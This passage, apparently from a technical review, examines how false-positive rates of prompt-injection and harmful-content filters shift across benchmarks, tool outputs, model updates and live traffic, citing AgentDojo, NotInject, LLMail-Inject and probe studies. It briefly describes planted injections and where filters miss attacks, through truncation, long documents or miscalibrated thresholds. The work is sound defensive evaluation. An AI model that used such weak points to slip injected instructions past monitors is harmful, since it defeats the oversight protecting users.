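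DeBERTa's zero false-positive result probably doesn't come from a cautious design, since ProtectAI v2, a filter from the same developer, flagged almost a third of AgentDojo's short tool outputs. The length of the documents is a more likely cause. When Liu and colleagues split the documents into segments and checked each one, most detectors missed fewer attacks with shorter segments but flagged many more harmless documents. Liu and colleagues don't establish whether the detectors failed to process the whole document or processed it all but missed the attack among the harmless text.

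### A miscount in the other direction

A calculation error can also make a filter with few false positives appear to have many. For example, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* corrected the published false-positive rate of one DonkeyRail configuration from 50.0% to 1.5%.

That configuration made a single yes-or-no check on how much two texts overlapped, so it could give only two scores. With a threshold between them, it flags only the texts with the higher score, and its false-positive rate is 1.5%. With the threshold at the lower score, it flags every text, and the rate is 100%. Linear interpolation at a threshold of 0.5 gave a rate of about 50%, which this filter can't have at any threshold.

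If the curve includes every score, this error can only raise the false-positive rate or leave it unchanged, because the line runs from the correct rate up to the rate at the next lower score. It can therefore turn a correct rate of zero into a positive one, but not the reverse.

### Checks that separate the causes

The quickest check is the detection rate at the same setting. A filter that flags attacks and harmless texts equally often provides no information, so a useful filter's detection rate should be clearly above the upper bound on its false-positive rate. PIShield passes this check on code review, where it detects 87% of attacks, but DeBERTa and EVD fail it on every task. The evaluator should repeat the check for each language and type of attack, because a filter can have a good average detection rate and still flag nothing in some of these groups.

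An evaluator can use known attacks as a control for the test software. They take attacks that the filter flags when sent alone and run them through the software in the same format and length as the benign inputs. For long documents, they should place copies at the beginning, middle and end. If the filter flags an attack alone but misses it at the end of a document, the software may have cut off the text. If the filter misses the attack in every position, the cause may be length or formatting, or the software may not be recording alarms at all.

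The evaluator should also count inputs without a verdict separately. If a filter flags none of 111 benign inputs but returns no verdict for six, its false-positive rate on the test could be anywhere from 0% to 5.4%. Publishing each decision, along with the original labels and any later changes, lets others recount the result and see which texts the evaluator removed.

For a scoring filter, the distance between the benign scores and the threshold indicates how fragile a zero is. In Maiorano's sweep, Prompt Guard 2 scored four benign questions between 0.031 and 0.05 and the other 107 below 0.01. At a threshold of 0.05, a slightly higher score would turn one of those four questions into a false positive. A threshold of 0.5 is at least ten times the highest benign score, so the zero is less fragile, but the filter misses 57 more attacks than at 0.05.

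A filter with a wide gap on ordinary questions can still give hard ones high scores. The DeBERTa filter that Shire and Kim trained scored almost a third of the hard questions at 0.9 or above. Fixed rules don't produce scores, but an evaluator can count near misses, such as harmless questions that contain two of a pattern's three required words.

Testing the filter on new benign inputs from another source shows whether the zero depends on the original texts. DonkeyRail's threshold of 0.99998 flagged none of the 192 legitimate test replies, but those replies used the same request templates as the calibration replies. A second evaluation tested on new templates and record formats. The new thresholds flagged none of the calibration replies, but 15 of 192 test replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from another (35.9%). A separate test set built from the same templates would not have revealed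 these false positives.

Hard benign inputs should include texts that quote attacks to explain them. *The Mirror Design Pattern* tested filters on 2,386 security documents, including reports that discuss attack patterns. Its small word-based classifier flagged 51.9% of them at a threshold of 0, while the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 21.3%. The paper concludes that Prompt Guard 2 is better on these documents, but the classifier flagged only 12.3% when its threshold was raised to 2. A fair ranking would also need both filters' detection rates at those settings.

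The editing history of a filter's rules can reveal whether a zero came from cautious design or from fitting the rules to the test, which the final score can't show. The history should show when the developer first ran the benign test set, which rules changed afterwards and how many versions they tried. If any rule changed in response to a test question, the evaluator needs new questions to estimate the false-positive rate.

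### Two clean results on NotInject

NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing words that are typical of attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced it to measure over-defence, the tendency to flag harmless text because of such words. NotInject's developers compared injection attacks with ordinary user inputs and picked out words that were much more frequent in the attacks. They removed words that this automatic comparison had wrongly selected, then used language models to write harmless prompts around the rest.

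*Safety Reconstructed* tested eight filter families on NotInject. The percentages imply 113 prompts for each number of trigger words, or 339 in all. The last column gives the average F1 on six separate benchmarks of harmful content, shown as a range for families with several sizes.

| Filter | One trigger word: flagged | Two | Three | F1 on harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.9% |
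| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.3–74.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 78.1% |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 75.8% |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 | 84.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 | 80.0–82.8% |
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 | 70.1–82.3% |

LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma both had zero false positives on NotInject, but LLaDA-Guard is much better at detecting harmful content. The paper doesn't state which of ShieldGemma's three sizes produced this result. The largest had an F1 of only 28.5% on the BeaverTails benchmark at a threshold of 0.5, which would mean a detection rate of about 17% if it raised no false alarms on that benchmark. ShieldGemma's scores ranked the texts much better than this F1 suggests, so it seems to flag few texts partly because the threshold is too high for its scores.

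LLaDA-Guard's design could also explain its zero. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a language model can restore them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The assumption that gives the better fit becomes the verdict. The score therefore depends on many words, which should limit the effect of a single trigger word. In the paper's tests, the same model detected harmful content less well when it gave a direct safe-or-unsafe verdict. But the paper gives no NotInject results for that version, so it doesn't establish that the scoring method caused the zero.

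Despite their zero false-positive results elsewhere, both filters wrongly flag some harmless prompts. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing mosquitoes, LLaDA-Guard flagged 12.1%, and the three sizes of ShieldGemma flagged between 2.0% and 10.2%.

Using NotInject for these filters is also a problem because they are trained to detect harmful content, such as violence or hate speech, and are unlikely to react to a word like "ignore". The paper doesn't test them on injection attacks. A fair check would run each filter on real injections containing the same trigger words. If it missed all of them, its zero on NotInject would only show that it is built to detect something else.

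### The tutor pipeline's zero

Several checks suggest that the pipeline's zero false positives come from its design. It blocked 53.7% of the attacks, so it does fire, and that rate is far above the 2.7% upper bound on its false-positive rate. Its misses are also consistent with narrow rules, since in English it caught every attack in three families and fewer than half in each of the other three.

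The benign questions weren't all easy to classify, either. NeMo Guardrails flagged 18 of them at its balanced setting, including six of the curious beginner's 21 questions. Prompt Guard 2 flagged two of those at a threshold of 0.031, and the pipeline passed all 21. Maiorano also reviewed the labels before running the evaluation, which makes it less likely that anyone relabelled questions to suit the result.

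Other evidence suggests that the zero comes from the test. Maiorano refined the rules repeatedly, and must have used either the test questions or other data that the paper doesn't describe, because the calibration set was used only to choose thresholds for outside classifiers. The benign questions are synthetic, and two quite different filters, Prompt Guard 2 at a threshold of 0.05 and NeMo at its permissive setting, also flagged none of them. This suggests that the questions are easy for any filter that isn't set strictly.

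The Portuguese results further weaken the explanation that the zero comes from cautious design. The pipeline missed 73.5% of Portuguese attacks, including every attack in three families. Where no rule exists for a kind of attack, the lack of false alarms reflects missing coverage rather than careful wording. Adding rules to close the gap could cause new false alarms, so the current zero wouldn't apply to the improved pipeline.

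Some of the printed patterns also match messages that a student could easily send. "Please give me a hint, not the full solution" contains the three words that one pattern requires, in the right order, although the student is asking for the kind of help the tutor should give. "I always forget the rules for operator precedence" matches the pattern for cancelled instructions. "Why does my code crash when I try to paste text?" matches a third pattern, which looks for "code", "to" and "paste". If the pipeline applies the patterns as printed, it will block all three messages, so its actual false-positive rate can't be exactly zero.

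The layer that checks the tutor's answers may have had no real answers to check. The row for no defence has a latency of 0.00 ms, and Maiorano describes adding a tutor model to the test system for a later analysis of the missed attacks, so the main benchmark apparently ran without one. One of this layer's patterns, meant to catch web scripts, looks for "on" followed by more letters and an equals sign. As printed, it would also match ordinary code such as "condition = True", which a programming tutor could write in any lesson on loops.

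Both explanations are probably partly right. The rules are narrow enough to make a false-positive rate like NeMo's 16% very unlikely, but the benchmark can't show whether the true rate is 0.1% or 2%. That depends on how often students ask questions like those three. A few hundred real questions in both languages, including pasted code and requests for hints, would be better evidence than more questions from the same bank, if Maiorano froze the rules first and ran the answer checks on real tutor output.

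## Does a measured false-positive rate hold when the text, the model or the traffic changes?

Operators use a measured false-positive rate to predict how many harmless requests a filter will block later. The prediction can fail if the filter screens a different kind of text, if a developer updates the language model it relies on, or if users send a different mix of requests. A larger calibration set reduces chance errors in the threshold but doesn't protect against any of these changes.

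### From ordinary text to tool outputs

A filter's false-positive rate can change a lot with the type of text, as when ProtectAI v2 raised many false alarms on tool outputs. To measure such rates, Liu needed tool outputs known to be harmless. AgentDojo and τ-bench both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack and recorded what the tools returned. These outputs contained no planted instructions, so every flag was a false positive.

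To get attacks in the same format, Liu planted them in the simulated data, reran the same calls and labelled an output as an attack if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt, which searched the outputs for the attack text, failed because AgentDojo breaks long text across lines. The search labelled every output containing one common attack as benign, so correct detections of that attack would have counted as false positives.

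Replaying the correct calls reproduces only what an agent would receive if it made no mistakes. A real agent also makes wrong calls and receives error messages, and Liu warns that real tool outputs are messier than simulated ones.

For all fifteen filters, the table gives false-positive rates at the default threshold of 0.5 and detection rates at a threshold that gives 1% false positives on each benchmark. The ordinary text consists of 7,504 passages from emails, web pages and READMEs (the description pages of software projects).

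| Filter | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo flagged | τ-bench flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
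| Sentinel v2 | 17.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| ProtectAI v2, small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
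| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% |

Filters with few false positives on one agent benchmark usually had few on the other. Liu measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of filter pairs that the two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For false positives, τ was 0.67, which means the benchmarks agreed on about 84% of the pairs, ignoring ties.

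The false-positive rates carried over much less well than the rankings. Ten filters flagged at least one output on each benchmark, and seven of those had a rate on one benchmark that was more than twice their rate on the other. Prompt Guard 1 went from 31.9% on AgentDojo to 4.8% on τ-bench, and Prismor went from 6.5% to 46.2%. A ranking from another benchmark can help somewhat in choosing between filters, but users who need to know how many harmless outputs a filter will block have to measure the rate on their own outputs.

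Horizon-Labs had no false positives on AgentDojo and a 0.7% false-positive rate on τ-bench, but the difference could be due to chance. If its true rate were 0.7% on both benchmarks and the outputs were independent, it would have had a 9% chance of flagging none of AgentDojo's 339 outputs. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 outputs in the two benchmarks, but it flagged 0.3% of the ordinary passages, or about 20 of them, so its zero false-positive result held only for tool outputs.

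Filters' false-positive rates on ordinary text poorly predicted their rates on tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of the ordinary passages and almost no tool outputs, while ProtectAI v1 flagged more tool outputs than ordinary passages. Formatting explains part of the difference. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the READMEs, many of which were full of tables, badges and links. When Liu removed the markup and kept the words, the rate fell to 5.6%.

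Detection rankings were less consistent between the two agent benchmarks than false-positive rankings. Kendall's τ for detection was 0.28, which means the benchmarks ordered about 64% of filter pairs the same way. With fifteen filters, this could be chance. Prismor caught far more attacks than Sheltron on AgentDojo but far fewer on τ-bench. Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used to score the filter, so an operator who had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

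PIGuard's results depended heavily on whether the test resembled its training data. On BIPIA's emails, tables and code, it flagged 0.2% of the benign inputs at its default threshold and caught 95.1% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Both results were far worse on AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 31% of the benchmark's clean emails. The attacks in the main BIPIA test weren't in the training data, but they came from the same generator and were inserted into the same kinds of text.

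PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, the best filter on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, but Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data. For the other filters, similarity to the training data is a plausible but unproven explanation, because only these two developers had published enough training data to check this.

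### Keeping the threshold on new data

A threshold set on one collection of texts may still keep the false-positive rate close to the target on another if the texts are similar. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers set the filters to keep false positives below 5% on an earlier test set and 300 synthetic emails. They later ran the filters with the same settings on 1,000 real business emails from the former energy company Enron. These emails were longer than the synthetic ones and included forwarded threads and ordinary requests to send a report.

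| Filter | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5.0% |
| Any of these | 10.0% |

TaskTracker compares a language model's internal activations before and after it reads an email. Its Phi-4 version was the only single filter above 5%. With 1,000 emails, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so its true rate could well be 5%. These settings held up much better than the defaults in Liu's test, perhaps because the organisers had calibrated them partly on emails and also tested them on emails.

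The comparison doesn't show how much each rate changed, because 5% was a ceiling and some filters may have started well below it. In a later analysis by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the judge flagged none of the synthetic emails but 5.0% of the Enron emails. The team had revised the judge's prompt between the competition's two phases, which might explain some of the difference.

Running all the filters together doubled the false-positive rate to 10%, although almost every filter met its own limit. If their false alarms had been independent, the combined rate would have been 14%, so some emails must have triggered more than one filter. An operator who wants at most 5% false positives from several filters has to calibrate them together. The text classifier added nothing to the false positives here, but in a replay of successful attacks from the first phase, its two versions caught only 60% and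 68%, while the judge caught 99.4%.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, kept thresholds fixed across a wider range of data. They trained several filters on 694 prompts, then chose the threshold that gave each filter the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign texts) on 149 validation prompts. They repeated this with three random splits and applied the fixed thresholds to four test sets. The first came from the same sources as the training data. The second mixed harmful requests from HarmBench with everyday instructions from Alpaca, the third combined injections with NotInject's hard benign prompts, and the fourth was Qualifire's larger injection benchmark. The table gives the average macro-F1 for four of the filters.

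| Filter | Same sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| DeBERTa | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.731 | 0.637 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.830 | 0.717 | 0.615 | 0.715 |
| Word frequencies | 0.595 | 0.496 | 0.808 | 0.673 |

Akinrele and Gowda retrained two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as classifiers. These did much better than the other filters on prompts from the same sources, but the simplest filter, which only weighs words and word pairs, did best on the set with NotInject. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to obvious attack wording in that set, so the result doesn't show that word frequencies work better in general.

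The results tables don't include the false-positive rate at each frozen threshold. However, the three new test sets contain equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, so the false-positive rate and the miss rate on each set add up to twice the error rate. DeBERTa classified 74.7% of the NotInject set correctly, so its two rates add up to about 51%, but the accuracy doesn't show how much of that comes from false positives. The validation set had only 41 benign prompts, too few to ensure a low false-positive rate even on unchanged data.

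A new threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. When Akinrele and Gowda set the threshold to give 1% false positives on each test set, DeBERTa caught 74.4% of attacks from the same sources, but 33.7% on HarmBench and Alpaca, 35.2% on the NotInject set and 9.8% on Qualifire's benchmark.

### Updating the model underneath

A filter can also give different results on the same texts. Some filters, including Gao's monitors, are probes that read a language model's internal activations. When the model's developer releases a new version, the activations change, so the probe can score the same text differently even though the operator hasn't changed the probe or its threshold.

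In their study of frozen probes, Shire and Kim measured how the false-positive rate changes when the model is updated. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor and ran the same probe on the same kind of prompts. They tested 16 public updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven.

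The table shows five of the updates. Each ratio is the average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
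| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

A base model is trained only to continue text, and its instruct version is trained further to follow instructions. In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058, its largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. An operator who checked only the detection rate would have thought the filter had improved. In the last row, the share of attacks detected at the threshold fell by half, again with little change in AUROC.

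AUROC can stay the same despite these changes. Suppose an update adds 0.10 to every score of the invented filter from the earlier example. With the threshold still at 0.50, the filter now flags every text that used to score 0.40 or more. Its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 30% and its detection rate from 80% to 90%. The order of the texts is the same, so AUROC is still 0.89.

Low false-positive rates are especially sensitive to such shifts. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 3.4%, and if it rises by a full standard deviation, 9.2%. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by a fifth, the rate becomes 2.6%.

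Real scores aren't exactly bell-shaped, so Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. In 90.5% of 63 tests on the second group of updates, this estimated the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one to within a factor of 1.5, compared with 73.0% for shifting alone. Among the 22 cases in which the rate had changed substantially, the figures were 77.3% and 40.9%, so the mean and the spread explain most of the change but not all of it.

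The kind of update may also affect the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on data meant to make it safer. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. Safety training seems to have moved benign prompts towards what the probe classified as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run on one model, so other models may react differently.

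The overall false-positive rate can also change little while the rate on hard benign inputs changes a lot. After the update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the overall rate rose by less than a fifth, but the probe flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous, 2.2 times as often. After the Mistral update in the first row, a probe at one middle layer flagged 48.0% of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, up from 5.3%.

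Restoring the false-positive rate after a model update is simple if the operator has kept the benign prompts used for calibration. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored prompts through each updated model and used the new scores to reset the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. In all nine comparisons where they tested this, the average rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Keeping only the old scores isn't enough, because the updated model has to process the prompts again.

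Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the earlier detection rate. The old threshold caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the Mistral update and 79.1% after it, while the new threshold caught 35.1%. The old threshold caught more after the update because it flagged far more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The new threshold is also based on stored prompts, so it may be wrong if users now send different ones.

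Counting false positives on the stored prompts also shows whether a reset is necessary. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, comparing the counts before and after the update identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly found no such change in 88.6% of the others. A rule based on AUROC identified only 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

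These results are for probes on open models with at most nine billion parameters. The false-positive rate rose most often in a group of updates that were mostly from a base model to its instruct version. Shire and Kim also used a different input format for that group, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update. A filter with its own weights, such as Prompt Guard 2, gives the same input the same score when the chatbot it protects is updated. NeMo Guardrails relied on GPT-4.1 in Maiorano's benchmark, so an operator with that setup should repeat the measurement whenever the underlying model changes.

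### Rates in live traffic

A filter's false-positive rate in use is the average of its rates on each kind of text it screens, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose an assistant runs ProtectAI v2 on emails and tool outputs, with the false-positive rates that Liu measured for emails (1.2%) and AgentDojo (30.1%). If 5% of the texts are tool outputs, the filter flags 2.6% of all harmless texts. If users start giving the assistant more complex tasks and tool outputs rise to half of the texts, it flags about 16%, even though the filter and the individual texts are the same.

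A threshold that adapts to live traffic can fail when attacks become more common. As an alternative to keeping benign prompts, Shire and Kim tried setting the new threshold to flag the same share of unlabelled traffic as before the update. When 1% of prompts were harmful before and after the update, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate on one of their two datasets fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the detection rate was only 20.5% to 22.9%.

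This happens because the method fixes the total number of alarms. Suppose it flags the 15 highest-scoring texts in every 1,000. The filter can catch every attack if 10 of those 1,000 texts are attacks, but if 50 are, it misses at least 35, however well it ranks the texts.

Live use also makes the false-positive rate harder to measure, because nobody has labelled the requests. An operator can count how many the filter blocks, but the count includes real attacks:

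share of requests blocked = *pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the share of attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Suppose a filter with a 90% detection rate blocks 0.5% of all requests. If 0.1% of requests are attacks, the false-positive rate is 0.41%. If 0.4% are attacks, it is 0.14%. When attacks are rare, the share blocked is at least a useful ceiling, since the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that even if every blocked request was harmless.

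For a more precise estimate than this ceiling, reviewers have to label the blocked requests, ideally mixed with some that passed so that the reviewers don't know which ones the filter blocked.

Laboratories that publish a refusal rate from live use also have to define it. A chatbot refuses some harmless requests without any filter, so the filter's effect is the difference between the refusal rates with and without it on the same conversations. A relative increase doesn't show how large that difference is. The 95% rise in false refusals that Meta reported for Llama Guard 3 as an input filter could mean a rise from 1% to 1.95% or from 5% to 9.75%. Laboratories also have to state the unit, because a long conversation can trigger a filter many times but counts only once in a rate per conversation.

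Measuring a very low false-positive rate precisely in live traffic requires a large sample. If a company found five wrongly blocked conversations in a sample of 5,000, it could report a rate of 0.1%, but the exact 95% interval would run from 0.03% to 0.23%.

Outsiders can seldom check a filter's false-positive rate on live traffic, because the conversations are private and the filter is often closed. Publishing the filter's decisions allows a partial check. Abdelnabi and colleagues couldn't release Microsoft's text classifier, so they published its output for every competition entry, which lets others recalculate its detection rate. Doing the same for false positives on private conversations would be much harder.

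None of these tests used current traffic from a working product. Liu's tool outputs were simulated, the Enron emails are real but were never requests to an AI assistant, and the other two studies used public collections of prompts. These tests show that false-positive rates can change a lot, but they can't confirm any particular company's reported rate. An operator can measure its own rate by starting in a logging mode, as Cloudflare recommends, and labelling a sample of the flagged requests.

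### From one output to a whole task

A filter with a low false-positive rate per text can still disrupt an agent, because the agent reads many texts to complete one task. The chance of blocking a harmless task with *k* independent outputs is 1 − (1 − *F*)^*k*, the same formula used earlier for a long text checked in segments. At a rate of 0.5% and 20 outputs, the chance is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. The table shows other combinations.

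| False-positive rate per output | 5 outputs | 20 outputs | 50 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

A filter set to the 1% false-positive target common in research would therefore stop almost one in five harmless tasks with 20 outputs. These figures assume that any flag ends the task. If the system instead drops the flagged output and continues, the agent may still succeed without that output, or it may finish the task with missing information.

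Real false alarms tend to cluster, as Prompt Guard 1's did on AgentDojo, which lowers the share of blocked tasks. The next table compares the formula with Liu's results on τ-bench, where tasks had 2.3 outputs on average.

| Filter | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by the formula | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
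| Prismor | 46.2% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |

The formula's estimates are accurate for Horizon-Labs and somewhat too high for the others. Some of the gap is because the formula uses the average number of outputs per task, while real tasks vary in length. For a task with 20 outputs, each with a 0.5% false-positive rate, the chance that the task is blocked lies between 0.5%, if false alarms always occur together, and 10%, if no task has more than one.

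An operator who is willing to block at most 1% of harmless tasks, each with 20 independent outputs, needs a filter with a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per output. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the operator would have to test almost 6,000 independent harmless outputs and find no false positives. That is nearly four times as many outputs as Liu collected from τ-bench. Testing whole tasks takes fewer trials, since 299 independent harmless tasks of the same kind, with none blocked, would support the 1% limit directly.
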